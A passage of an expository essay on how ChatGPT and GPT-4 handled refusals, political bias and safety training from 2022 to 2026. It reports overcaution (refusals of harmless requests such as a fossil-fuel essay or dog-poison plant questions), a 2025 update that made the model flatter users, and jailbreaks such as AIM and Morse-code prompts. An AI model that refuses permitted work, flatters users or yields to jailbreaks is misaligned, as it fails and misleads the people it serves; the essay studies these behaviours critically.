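| Opinion questions | 97.6% | 22.1% | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Over the same three months, GPT-4 became stricter about sensitive questions and GPT-3.5 slightly more permissive. The drop in the number of questions GPT-4 answered is too large to dismiss as chance. GPT-3.5 answered six more questions, an increase that might not have appeared with a different set of a hundred.

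Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June. That version was much better at resisting the AIM jailbreak, although AIM still worked on almost a third of the questions. It also gave less explanation when it refused. Its average reply to a sensitive question shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, and in one example "Sorry, but I cannot assist with that" replaced a paragraph of reasons. A user who gets the shorter reply can't tell what to change in a harmless request.

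The opinion questions matter more for over-refusal because most of them are harmless. In March, GPT-4 picked an answer when asked whether the United States would become less important in the world. In June, it responded that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. OpenAI may have intended the change, so it isn't clearly a fault. But if the change was a side effect of safety training, it is the kind of tradeoff Alexander had warned about.

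A refusal rate of this kind doesn't measure what a model can do, and some of the other results from Chen and colleagues are also easy to mistake for measures of ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, despite the instruction to reply with code only. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of its programs passed the tests, up from 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at programming.

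GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, but the June version called nearly every number composite, and since half of the numbers in the test were composite, it was right about half the time. It had also stopped working through the problem step by step when asked to. These results can't show how much mathematical ability it had lost, if any.

This objection has less force for refusals, because a model's ability to answer a harmless question doesn't help a user who gets an apology instead. The objection does imply that a rise in refusals is not evidence that the model has become less capable, though frustrated users often describe it that way.

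### The flattering update of April 2025

More than two years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI still had trouble predicting what an update would do. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

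In 2022, Altman recommended the thumbs-down button as a way for users to improve ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the model's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

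The episode supports the developers' case for learning from public use, since two days of public use exposed what OpenAI's tests had missed. But the company might have caught the problem by paying more attention to its own staff. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the test results and a small trial with users looked good.

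OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes had lacked detail. It promised to tell users about even subtle changes and to include known limitations. Its release notes from the winter of 2022–23 had no such explanations, which would have helped users arguing about fossil fuels.

### Why nobody can now measure the early refusals

OpenAI did not publish refusal rates for any version of ChatGPT from its first eleven weeks, so its 15 December promise of fewer refusals has no baseline, and outsiders can no longer measure one. On 13 February 2023 OpenAI said it would keep the version that Turbo had replaced "around for a while". On 3 May it announced that it would retire a model called Legacy (GPT-3.5), probably the same one, on 10 May. Users could keep their old conversations, but any new message would go to the default model.

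Even the legacy model would have been a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaved at launch, because OpenAI had updated it in December and twice in January. The oldest versions that Chen and colleagues could test through OpenAI's API dated from March 2023, after all the updates in the release notes above.

The surviving evidence consists mainly of screenshots and published transcripts, which can't show how often ChatGPT refused. Later complaints can't show this either. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, reported that users were again accusing ChatGPT of refusing and ignoring too many prompts. Altman's reply, like the note of 15 December 2022, promised an improvement but didn't quantify it.

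A proper measurement would require the original model, a fixed list of requests, many replies to each, and a judgment about which requests the model should have answered. OpenAI could still do this if it has kept the old models. Its records of early conversations might also show how often ordinary users were refused, which a list of test questions cannot reveal.

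## OpenAI's statement of February 2023 and its rules for reviewers

On 16 February 2023, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, its fullest account so far of how it wanted ChatGPT to behave. With it, the company released part of its guidelines for reviewers, the people who wrote and ranked example replies. OpenAI was responding to eleven weeks of complaints, mainly from conservatives, that ChatGPT leaned to the political left.

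### The complaints

Complaints began almost immediately. Between 2 and 4 December 2022, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen tweeted that the pressure to censor AI would far exceed the pressure on social media, according to a collection of his remarks on Chicago Boyz. That month Sam Altman complained that people coaxed racist and sexist replies out of OpenAI's tools and then took offence at them. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was no longer involved with it, responded on 16 December that the danger of training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was "deadly", according to Fortune (2023).

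Critics soon had many examples besides ChatGPT's refusal to write a poem about Donald Trump. Fox News reported that ChatGPT declined to write a story about Hunter Biden, the president's son, in the style of the New York Post, because it could not produce "inflammatory or biased" content. According to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, right-wing outlets also objected when ChatGPT said that using a racial slur is never morally permissible, even to disarm a nuclear bomb.

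ChatGPT refused a request in the Hunter Biden case and gave an opinion that the critics disliked in the nuclear bomb case. Correcting one of these faults can make the other worse, since a model that learns to avoid opinions may also learn to avoid writing one-sided essays when requested.

One critic quoted in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* accepted that no AI software can be politically neutral but thought OpenAI had "overcorrected". The company wanted to avoid a repeat of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after it began posting racial slurs.

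### A German voting quiz

While critics collected screenshots, a few researchers tried to measure ChatGPT's politics with questionnaires. In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) reported giving ChatGPT two voting quizzes and a general political test, apparently in December 2022. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results.

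Their first quiz was the Wahl-O-Mat, which German voters use to compare their views with those of the parties. It has 38 statements, such as "Air traffic should be taxed higher." The researchers told ChatGPT to answer only agree, disagree or neutral, but it usually added a paragraph of explanation.

The quiz then compared ChatGPT's answers with each party's official positions, giving one point for the same answer, half a point if only one of the two was neutral, and nothing for opposite answers. ChatGPT matched the Greens on 21 statements, earned half a point on 13 and contradicted them on four, for a score of 27.5 out of 38, or 72%. In those four cases, it opposed a general speed limit on motorways and supported abolishing a tax surcharge, restricting asylum to the politically persecuted and letting companies decide whether staff may work from home.

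The table shows how closely ChatGPT matched each party on the first run and on a second run with identical prompts. For comparison, the last column gives the score of an imaginary respondent who answers "neutral" 38 times, calculated from the party positions that Hartmann and colleagues list.

| Party, from left to right | First run | Identical second run | Always neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 67% | 63% | 53% |
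| Social democrats | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Greens | 72% | 66% | 53% |
| Liberals | 55% | 51% | 62% |
| Conservatives | 55% | 57% | 62% |
| Nationalists | 38% | 45% | 53% |

In both runs, ChatGPT matched the three left-leaning parties better than a neutral respondent would have, and the other three worse. The direction of the lean is therefore fairly clear, but its size is uncertain, because the gap between ChatGPT's match with the Greens and its match with the Conservatives fell from 17 points to nine when the researchers asked the same questions again.

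Hartmann and colleagues also reversed the order of the statements, phrased the requests more politely, translated them into Spanish, and inserted a "not" into each statement. The Greens came first or tied for first every time. The version with "not" is the most useful check because ChatGPT had agreed with 20 of the original statements and disagreed with only five. If it merely tended to agree, negating the statements would have pushed it towards the opposite parties, but its match with the Greens was 75%.

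The paper's total of 630 political statements includes repeats. The three questionnaires contain 130 different statements, and the researchers put 100 of them to ChatGPT six times each.

They also concluded that ChatGPT favoured the Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than German voters did in the 2021 election. They divided ChatGPT's match with each party by the sum of its matches with all six, and treated the result as a share of the vote. But this method gives every party a fairly large share. Even a respondent who always answered "neutral" would give the Socialists about 16%, nearly 11 points above their actual share, so most of the 13.7 points come from the method.

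The other two tests gave similar results. On a Dutch voting quiz with 30 statements, ChatGPT matched the Greens best, at 47%, followed by the Socialists and the Social Democrats at 40% each. On the Political Compass, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option, it scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. It agreed that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime and disagreed that the rich pay too much tax.

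### Rozado's three rounds

David Rozado, who later tested OpenAI's filter with insults, gave ChatGPT political quizzes over several weeks, and his results are rare evidence of whether the updates changed anything. He began with four quizzes on 5 and 6 December, and *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (2022) describes their results as consistent. One quiz put ChatGPT among "Establishment Liberals".

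Rozado repeated the four quizzes about two weeks later, after the 15 December update, and thought that OpenAI had moved the model towards the centre. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, he wrote in his newsletter that three of the four results had shifted. In his journal article, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (Rozado, 2023), he put the number at two.

After the update of 9 January, Rozado ran 15 quizzes, and 14 of them classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. The exception, the Nolan Test, put it in the centre. He then described his December results as preliminary and concluded that the model probably did have a bias.

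Rozado's results do not show that OpenAI moved ChatGPT to the centre in December and back again in January. He tested by hand and could send only a limited number of messages, so he could not repeat each quiz often enough to tell a small change from chance. His few retakes suggested only mild variation, but even that could explain a shift on two or three of the four quizzes.

The 15 quizzes are also not fully independent, because six came from one website, IDRlabs, and one of those six appears to be the Spanish version of another. Rozado published all of the conversations, so anyone can check how he classified the replies.

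### What the questionnaires can show

These tests are good evidence that early ChatGPT tended to pick left-of-centre answers when a user made it choose. Two research teams found this independently with different quizzes, and the pattern held when the wording and language changed. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found both models still in the left-libertarian part of the Political Compass.

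The quizzes are much weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because the researchers had to push ChatGPT into answering. Hartmann and colleagues told it which words it could use, and Rozado often added "please choose one of the following". OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to avoid taking sides, and ChatGPT often said it was neutral when asked about its politics. Requiring an answer excluded this response, which users would normally see.

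The 9 January version of ChatGPT refused to answer some questions in the Pew Research Center's quiz, so Rozado used the 15 December version's answers instead. A quiz can't score a refusal, although refusals are the most interesting result for users who complain about them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later made a similar point about another study of ChatGPT's politics. They found that models were far more likely to answer without bias when given an open question instead of a list of options, according to Willison's summary in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023). The study they criticised had also tested an older model instead of ChatGPT.

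The studies also did little repeat testing. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) lists how researchers ran the Political Compass on language models. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their original prompts once, and the paper lists no robustness tests for Rozado. A student thesis reused Rozado's results, so it does not independently confirm them.

A single score may also hide opposing slants that cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a model's "net liberal lean", the percentage of its replies that judges call liberal minus the percentage they call conservative. A model that gives 50 liberal replies and 50 conservative ones scores zero, as does a model that gives 100 neutral ones. The researchers found that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, had a moderate score partly because it sounded conservative on security and national strength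 but liberal on social justice.

A political quiz's results also depend on where its makers place the centre. Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), a blog post on Rozado's early results, emphasized ChatGPT's "pro-Western" views more than its left-wing ones. Rozado noted that political quizzes may be unreliable and may leave out less common views.

The questionnaires do little to explain why ChatGPT leaned left. Hartmann and colleagues and Rozado both listed the text from the internet, the people who rated replies, and the filters as possible causes. Rozado also listed the instructions given to the raters, and argued that a politically diverse group should vet those instructions. In February 2023, OpenAI published some of them for the first time.

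### The statement

In the post, OpenAI accepted that many of the complaints were valid and had uncovered real limitations, then tried to correct what it considered misconceptions about how ChatGPT worked. Much of the post describes pre-training and fine-tuning.

OpenAI newly disclosed that its guidance to reviewers was sometimes specific, as in "do not complete requests for illegal content", and sometimes much vaguer, as in "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". It also disclosed that it met with reviewers weekly to answer their questions and clarify the guidance. An outsider who reads the written guidelines therefore can't know what else OpenAI told reviewers in those meetings.

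In its most direct admission, OpenAI wrote that "in some cases ChatGPT currently refuses outputs that it shouldn't", and that in other cases it failed to refuse when it should. The company believed it could improve on both, but gave no rate for either error and no target.

OpenAI said its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". This claim is about OpenAI's intentions and doesn't deny that ChatGPT leaned left, so the questionnaire results can't refute it. The guidelines provide limited support for it.

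But an engineer can't find and remove a learned tendency the way they would a software bug. An unintended bias may also result from deliberate choices, such as whom OpenAI hired as reviewers or which harms it worried about most. OpenAI acknowledged that the reviewers' backgrounds were a potential source of bias and said it was working on a way to share demographic information about them without breaching their privacy.

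OpenAI also promised clearer instructions for reviewers on bias and on controversial figures and themes. It was researching how to make fine-tuning easier to understand and control, drawing on Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a method in which a model judges replies against written principles so that people have to label fewer of them.

### The three plans

OpenAI's plans had three parts. The company first promised to improve ChatGPT's default behaviour, meaning what it does when a user has not asked for anything different. This covered bias, both kinds of refusal error, and made-up information.

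OpenAI's second plan was to let users customise ChatGPT. Altman had argued in January that users should be able to write a few pages about their values and how they want the AI to behave, "because it should be your AI", The Verge reported. OpenAI wrote that this would mean allowing outputs that other people, including its own staff, might strongly disagree with.

Customisation is a sensible response to complaints about political bias, because no single style of answer will satisfy everybody. One user could choose one-sided essays and another careful summaries. But many people will never change the settings, so the defaults would still shape most conversations. Customisation also does not help if the model misclassifies a harmless request as one it should refuse.

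OpenAI warned that extreme customisation could help people misuse the technology and could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Some bounds would therefore always apply, whatever the user wanted. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users caused similar sycophancy without any customisation.

OpenAI's last plan was to let the public influence the defaults and the bounds. Its Charter, the company's statement of principles, commits it to avoid "undue concentration of power". OpenAI thought making every decision alone would break that commitment, so it wanted many decisions made collectively.

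The steps OpenAI cited were small. It had invited outside experts to attack its models and had recently begun asking for public views on AI in education. It was in the early stages of piloting ways to consult the public on system behaviour and on disclosure mechanisms such as watermarks, and was exploring outside audits of its safety work. It did not explain how it would weigh public input or whether a public decision would bind the company. It promised to share more in the coming months.

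### The rules for reviewers

OpenAI published the guidelines as a separate document, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which dealt with requests for inappropriate content, "culture war" topics and other tricky subjects. OpenAI said it was sharing only the portion about political and controversial topics.

Kopytoff reported that ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for inappropriate content, for example by replying "I can't answer that." The list included erotic material, text that celebrates violence or encourages people to hurt themselves, bullying and other harassment, and hatred of people for a protected characteristic. It also included attempts to "influence the political process". Most of these categories resemble those of the separate filter, which had no political category.

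The culture war section mentioned abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights, along with "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle". Reviewers were to favour replies that described the viewpoints of people and movements and broke loaded questions into simpler factual ones. The assistant was not to affiliate with a side, such as a political party, or judge a group as good or bad.

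If a user asked for an argument in favour of something, the assistant should generally write it unless the request was inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI defined "inflammatory or dangerous" as promoting ideas, actions or crimes that had led to "massive loss of life", such as genocide, slavery and terrorist attacks. Even then, the assistant could describe the arguments of historical people and movements, as long as it did not make them in its own voice.

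The next table applies these rules to some sample requests. Only the request about fossil fuels is OpenAI's own example.

| Request | Reply the guidelines favoured |
|---|---|
| Which side is right about abortion? | Describe the main viewpoints without joining one |
| Is the tax system rigged against ordinary people? | Split the question into factual ones, such as who pays how much |
| Write an argument for using more fossil fuels | Write it, without qualifiers |
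| Write an argument for slavery | Do not argue for it, but describe what its historical defenders argued |
| Write a pornographic story | Decline |

Under these rules, many of ChatGPT's political refusals were mistakes. The guidelines allowed one-sided essays on nearly any subject of political debate, which made them more permissive than many critics assumed.

A one-sided essay on a political subject can also be an attempt to influence the political process, which was on the list of requests ChatGPT should decline. According to Western Standard, the speech that ChatGPT first refused and then wrote for Nick Wiebe, a campaigner for the Canadian oil and gas industry, asked people to make sure politicians understood the industry's importance. A reviewer could reasonably have treated it as an argument ChatGPT should write or as political campaigning it should decline. The reporting on the guidelines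 does not show how OpenAI separated the two.

### The fossil-fuel case

OpenAI's rule about fossil fuels can be compared directly with what ChatGPT did, because the company's example was nearly the same request that the author Alex Epstein had made in December 2022. Chicago Boyz dated his tweet about ChatGPT's refusal to Friday, 23 December, while The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, dated his request to Saturday. Time zones may explain the difference.

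ChatGPT told Epstein that writing the argument went against its "programming to generate content that promotes the use of fossil fuels", presumably meaning its programming not to generate such content. Chicago Boyz took the mention of programming as a sign that people had deliberately changed the model. The mention is weak evidence of that, since ChatGPT also cited its programming when it refused to write a gory story, and it had learned such phrases from examples. ChatGPT gave a different reason when it refused the blog's request in the new year.

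Epstein asked Altman why OpenAI had the policy. Altman answered that the refusal was "unintended" and that getting such things right would take time and more research. He added that OpenAI wanted people to get the behaviour they wanted "within very wide bounds", and promised to say more in January. OpenAI published its statement in mid-February, making the same two points at greater length.

The process could have gone wrong in three places. OpenAI might have given reviewers the wrong rule, the reviewers might have taught the model something other than that rule, or the model might have generalized wrongly from examples that were individually fine.

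The published rule is clearly not at fault, but it may not have existed when Epstein complained. The document was dated July 2022, but Kopytoff reported that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December because of what it had learned from the launch. The guidelines introduce the example with the words "a user asked for", which could refer to Epstein. If OpenAI added the example after his complaint, reviewers before then had only the general instruction to write arguments that were not inflammatory or dangerous. Some of them might have considered fossil fuels dangerous, though Altman's answer suggests that OpenAI never intended that reading.

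The reviewers could also have had a good reason to mark down essays for fossil fuels. Weeks before the refusal, according to The Post Millennial, ChatGPT had given Epstein an argument that there was a "lack of concrete evidence" that humans are the main cause of climate change. That claim is false, and reviewers were supposed to value truthfulness. If they ranked such essays below refusals, the model could have learned to avoid the whole subject, even though there are honest arguments for fossil fuels, such as their low cost and reliability.

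The third explanation, that the model generalised badly, fits the details best. ChatGPT refused to give the writer at Chicago Boyz an argument in its own voice but would report other people's arguments, which is the approach the guidelines set out for genocide and slavery. It may have learned that pattern from examples about atrocities and applied it to a topic that people also discuss in terms of mass harm.

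The explanations overlap, and OpenAI has not published the reviewers' rankings that would distinguish them. The training itself was at fault if reviewers had ranked refusals above essays on fossil fuels, but if they had never ranked any such replies, the fault lay in how the model generalised. Chance probably played a part too.

The quizzes suggest that ChatGPT's refusals were also influenced by its lean towards environmental positions, which appeared even when nobody asked for a position. When Hartmann and colleagues requested a short poem about the climate, it wrote about heat waves, wildfires and the need to act. A model with that tendency would probably refuse requests about fossil fuels more readily than requests about, say, wind farms.

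### An unintended lean

Levin (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*, offered a broader explanation of how neutral instructions could produce a left-leaning model. He suggested that far-right writers online mix their politics with slurs and open threats, while far-left extremists are usually more careful with their language. A model that learns to avoid toxic text would also learn to avoid ideas that often appear near it, including ordinary conservative ones. When a user asked ChatGPT why it had refused to write the poem about Trump, it answered that he was "widely associated with hate speech".

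The idea is plausible and matches how over-refusal seems to work elsewhere, with models treating harmless words as suspect because they often appear near harmful ones. But the evidence for it is thin. ChatGPT's explanations of its own refusals are unreliable, and Levin did not compare the model before and after its safety training, which would be the obvious test. The idea also does less to explain why ChatGPT picked left-wing answers in the quizzes on subjects such as rent limits and flight taxes, which have little to do with hate speech.

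Levin also argued that the people who trained ChatGPT could not have taught it progressive politics, because most of them were low-paid workers in Kenya. The evidence does not show that most of them were. The Kenyan workers whom TIME interviewed had labelled toxic passages for a detection tool, and OpenAI has not identified the reviewers who ranked ChatGPT's replies.

### Reactions

Some readers found the statement too vague to be useful. Boucher (2023), a blogger who responded the next day, called it "a frustrating read". OpenAI had promised to be transparent about its intentions and progress, but Boucher also wanted to know its methods. He wondered why the company had published rules dated July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's launch, when most of the complaints came after the launch. He asked to see the current version.

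His criticism was fair, even if the December update had already changed the text. OpenAI's snapshot did not show what the company had revised after launch, so readers could not tell which refusals had led to which new rules. They also could not compare the rules with the dated versions of the model.

Boucher then tested the fossil-fuel rule himself. ChatGPT gave him the arguments, but it first said that it could not take a position on a controversial issue, and it ended with a paragraph on pollution, climate change and alternative energy. "If those shouldn't be considered qualifiers, then what are they?" he asked. At least in his one attempt, ChatGPT followed the rule's instruction to provide the arguments but not its instruction to leave out qualifiers.

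The qualifiers also show why the rule was hard to teach. The guidelines barred the assistant from affiliating with a side, and a reminder that it has no position is an easy way to comply. A reviewer who cared about balance might well have preferred the version with the caveats. OpenAI wanted the model to be neutral when asked for its view but one-sided when asked for an essay, and the two requests can look very similar.

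Boucher's other objections concerned power. He noted that OpenAI had promised widespread access to AI, benefits from it and influence over it, but not ownership. "Influence is not the same as ownership," he wrote, arguing that owners decide what to build, how to build it and who profits. He thought a company that wanted to avoid concentrating power should consider sharing ownership, and he praised Stability AI for releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion openly. He also found the phrase "limits defined by society" vague because OpenAI did not explain which society it meant or how that society would set the limits.

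In *my thoughts on 'As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI’'*, Greenhalgh (2023) thought that OpenAI had a responsibility to shape ChatGPT's output as long as it controlled and profited from the chatbot, but saw a legitimate question about how much influence one company should have. The Verge asked whether ChatGPT should repeat the discredited view that climate change is a natural cycle just because a vocal group believes it, and whether OpenAI should decide what is misinformation and what is controversy.

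Rozado's article offers a partial answer. He thought that AI systems could legitimately take a side where the evidence settles a question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, but should present balanced arguments on questions of value, such as abortion or the death penalty. This distinction is hard to apply to fossil fuels, because the causes of climate change are a matter of fact, but how much warming to accept in exchange for cheap energy is partly a matter of value. An essay of the kind Epstein wanted would involve both.

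### The case for the statement

The statement still deserves some credit. OpenAI admitted errors in both directions and published internal rules that its critics could use against it, when it could have kept fixing the embarrassing examples quietly, as it had since December. Companies that moderate other people's speech are rarely eager to do that. Anthropic had already listed the principles behind its assistant in the *Constitutional AI* paper, but the public could not yet use that assistant, so outsiders could not compare the principles with its behaviour.

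Before OpenAI published the rules on 16 February, a critic who accused ChatGPT of bias for refusing to write an essay on fossil fuels could assume that OpenAI had ordered the refusal, and the company could only deny it. Once the rules were public, anyone could make the same request and compare the reply with the written rule, as Boucher did within a day.

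## What became of the rules and promises, March 2023 to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than a month after its statement on how AI systems should behave. It had finished pre-training the model in August 2022 and spent the months before release testing it and training it further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and safety training, an early version refused some innocuous requests and hedged too much, as ChatGPT did.

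### Rewards for refusing and rewards for answering

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with written examples, rankings and a reward model, as it had done with ChatGPT. The model still gave unwanted replies to requests for which OpenAI's instructions to raters had been too vague. So the company added a second grader, GPT-4 itself, which it called a rule-based reward model. This grader used a rubric written by people to classify each reply as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer.

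OpenAI gave GPT-4 the extra reward for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. To get difficult examples of safe requests, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible, then checked that GPT-4 did not refuse them.

A worried owner's question about which garden plants could poison a dog is this kind of request. In the invented example from ChatGPT's training, the reward model scored a refusal at 1.2 and a full answer at 0.4, so the model learned to refuse. One extra point for answering would raise the answer's score to 1.4. At the weaker of the two penalty settings (β = 0.2), the model would then refuse about one owner in 25 instead of six in seven. OpenAI set the new signal's weight to outweigh the old reward model's "undesired preferences" and rewrote some of the rankings that conflicted with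 the new signal.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example in which an early GPT-4 would not help a user find cheap cigarettes. The later version still declined to endorse smoking, but suggested duty-free shops and discount websites.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. It handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often. On a public collection of sentence openings that tends to provoke toxic text, GPT-4 wrote something toxic 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

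These figures mostly measure caution. OpenAI gave no separate rate for refusals of harmless requests, so outsiders could not tell how well the part of the reward that discouraged such refusals had worked. The nearest evidence is a blind comparison on 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and the API. Labellers preferred GPT-4's reply to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of them, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 61.1%. A needless refusal would usually lose such a comparison, but so would a dull or mistaken answer, so these percentages do not measure refusals alone.

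GPT-4's refusals also changed. Chen and colleagues found that by June 2023 it was declining most of the opinion-poll questions it had answered in March, and that its refusals had shrunk to a single sentence. A sample rubric published by OpenAI may explain the shorter refusals. One of its options is a refusal that consists only of an apology and a statement of inability, with no reasons and no mention of policy. OpenAI did not say that it rewarded this style, but "Sorry, but I cannot assist with that" fits the option almost perfectly. The reasons ChatGPT gave in 2022 were often wrong, so one advantage of short refusals is that they can't mislead users about why the model refused.

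The wording of a request also still affected whether the model refused it. Shane Jones, a software engineer, found that GPT-4 would sometimes generate images from requests in Morse code that it refused in English, and OpenAI acknowledged the fault. OpenAI kept the rule-based grader for later models. Its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes rubrics made of small statements about a reply, such as that it is judgmental or refers to safety policies.

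### Judging the reply as well as the request

These rewards still divided requests into those to answer and those to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this approach fails for "dual-use" questions, whose answers can be used for both good and bad purposes.

OpenAI researchers sent o3, a model the company had trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but said it could not help when the question was blunter. Neither request included a purpose, and a fireworks technician could have sent either. A model that judges only the request can only infer the purpose from the phrasing.

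The approach also leaves the company with two bad options if some questions about viruses are dangerous to answer in detail. It can refuse nearly all questions about viruses and turn away students, or it can answer them and take the risk.

OpenAI's alternative is the safe completion, a reply that helps as far as is safe. Training first shows the model examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer to a harmless request, general guidance without working details when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

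r = h × s

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy. Both run from 0 to 1. A severe or definite violation gets s = 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by offering a useful alternative or a well-explained refusal.

The scores below are invented, for a request like the one about pyrotechnics.

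| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Some of the technical details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Safety standards, and how to get the figures from a manufacturer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, the bare refusal earns only a sixth of the top reward. If they were added, it would get 1.1 and the best reply 1.6, so refusing would earn more than two-thirds of the top reward. Multiplying the scores therefore strongly rewards a model for finding something useful to offer.

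The formula can also fail when the safety grader is too lenient or too strict. A complete answer with h = 0.9 would outscore the safe guidance whenever its safety score was above 0.67, so a lenient grader could teach the model to reveal slightly too much. If a strict grader gave the list of plants that poison dogs a safety score of only 0.3, the list would still outscore a flat refusal, 0.3 to 0.1, which is an improvement on 2022. But a reply that told the owner to ask a vet, with h = 0.5 and s = 1, would outscore the list. The model would then give vague answers instead of refusing, and a count of refusals would miss the problem.

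OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing so that the test became whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. Under that test, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. The user's intent still matters in some cases. If a user says they want to blow up a building, for example, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

### How well safe completions worked

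Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions but which differed from o3 in many other ways. The controlled pair is therefore better evidence about the method, while the production pair is better evidence about what users got.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on other prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illegal acts. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared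 with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour:

| | Share rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The helpfulness results from people are more convincing than those from the automatic graders. On the automatic scale of 1 to 4, a hard refusal scores 1 by definition, while a refusal with safety advice scores at least 2. The safe-completion model gained more than a full point on malicious prompts, but a good part of that must come from replacing "I can't help with that" with a longer refusal. It is also debatable whether someone with bad intentions should receive a more helpful refusal, though the reply does no harm if it is safe.

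The gains on harmless requests were small in the controlled pair. The test prompts all came from sensitive subjects, so the study doesn't measure how often over-refusal happens in ordinary use. In Jordan's tests of August 2026, GPT-5 mini still refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts. It also often apologised before answering, which is roughly what a safe completion looks like.

Other researchers have kept refusals and tried to improve them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change which requests a model refuses, but shapes the refusal into an explanation with constructive alternatives. Anthropic had a similar aim for *Constitutional AI* in 2022.

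### Customisation, public input and outside checks

In February 2023, OpenAI promised to improve ChatGPT's default behaviour, let users customise it, and give the public a say in its rules.

In July 2023, five months after promising customisation, OpenAI introduced custom instructions, a setting where users write what ChatGPT should know about them and how it should respond in later conversations. Sam Altman had imagined users writing a few pages about their values, but the setting offered two boxes of 1,500 characters each, closer to one page in total. OpenAI thus kept the promise in a modest form. Custom instructions could change the tone and length of replies, but they only gave the same model more text to interpret.

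OpenAI sought public input on a small scale. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. When it revised its rules in February 2025, it ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. In August 2025 it published a survey of about a thousand people on how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules in response. OpenAI decided what to ask and which answers to adopt, and no vote or panel could overrule it. In October 2026 the company itself described the arrangement as one in which OpenAI writes the rules and sets the boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*.

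OpenAI had said only that it was exploring outside audits, and its record on them is harder to judge. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. OpenAI picked the experts and admitted that they came mostly from English-speaking Western countries. The experts were looking for new dangers, not checking whether the model refused everything it should under OpenAI's rules and nothing else. Outsiders could hardly check that until OpenAI had published a fuller set of rules.

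### From the reviewer guidelines to the Model Spec

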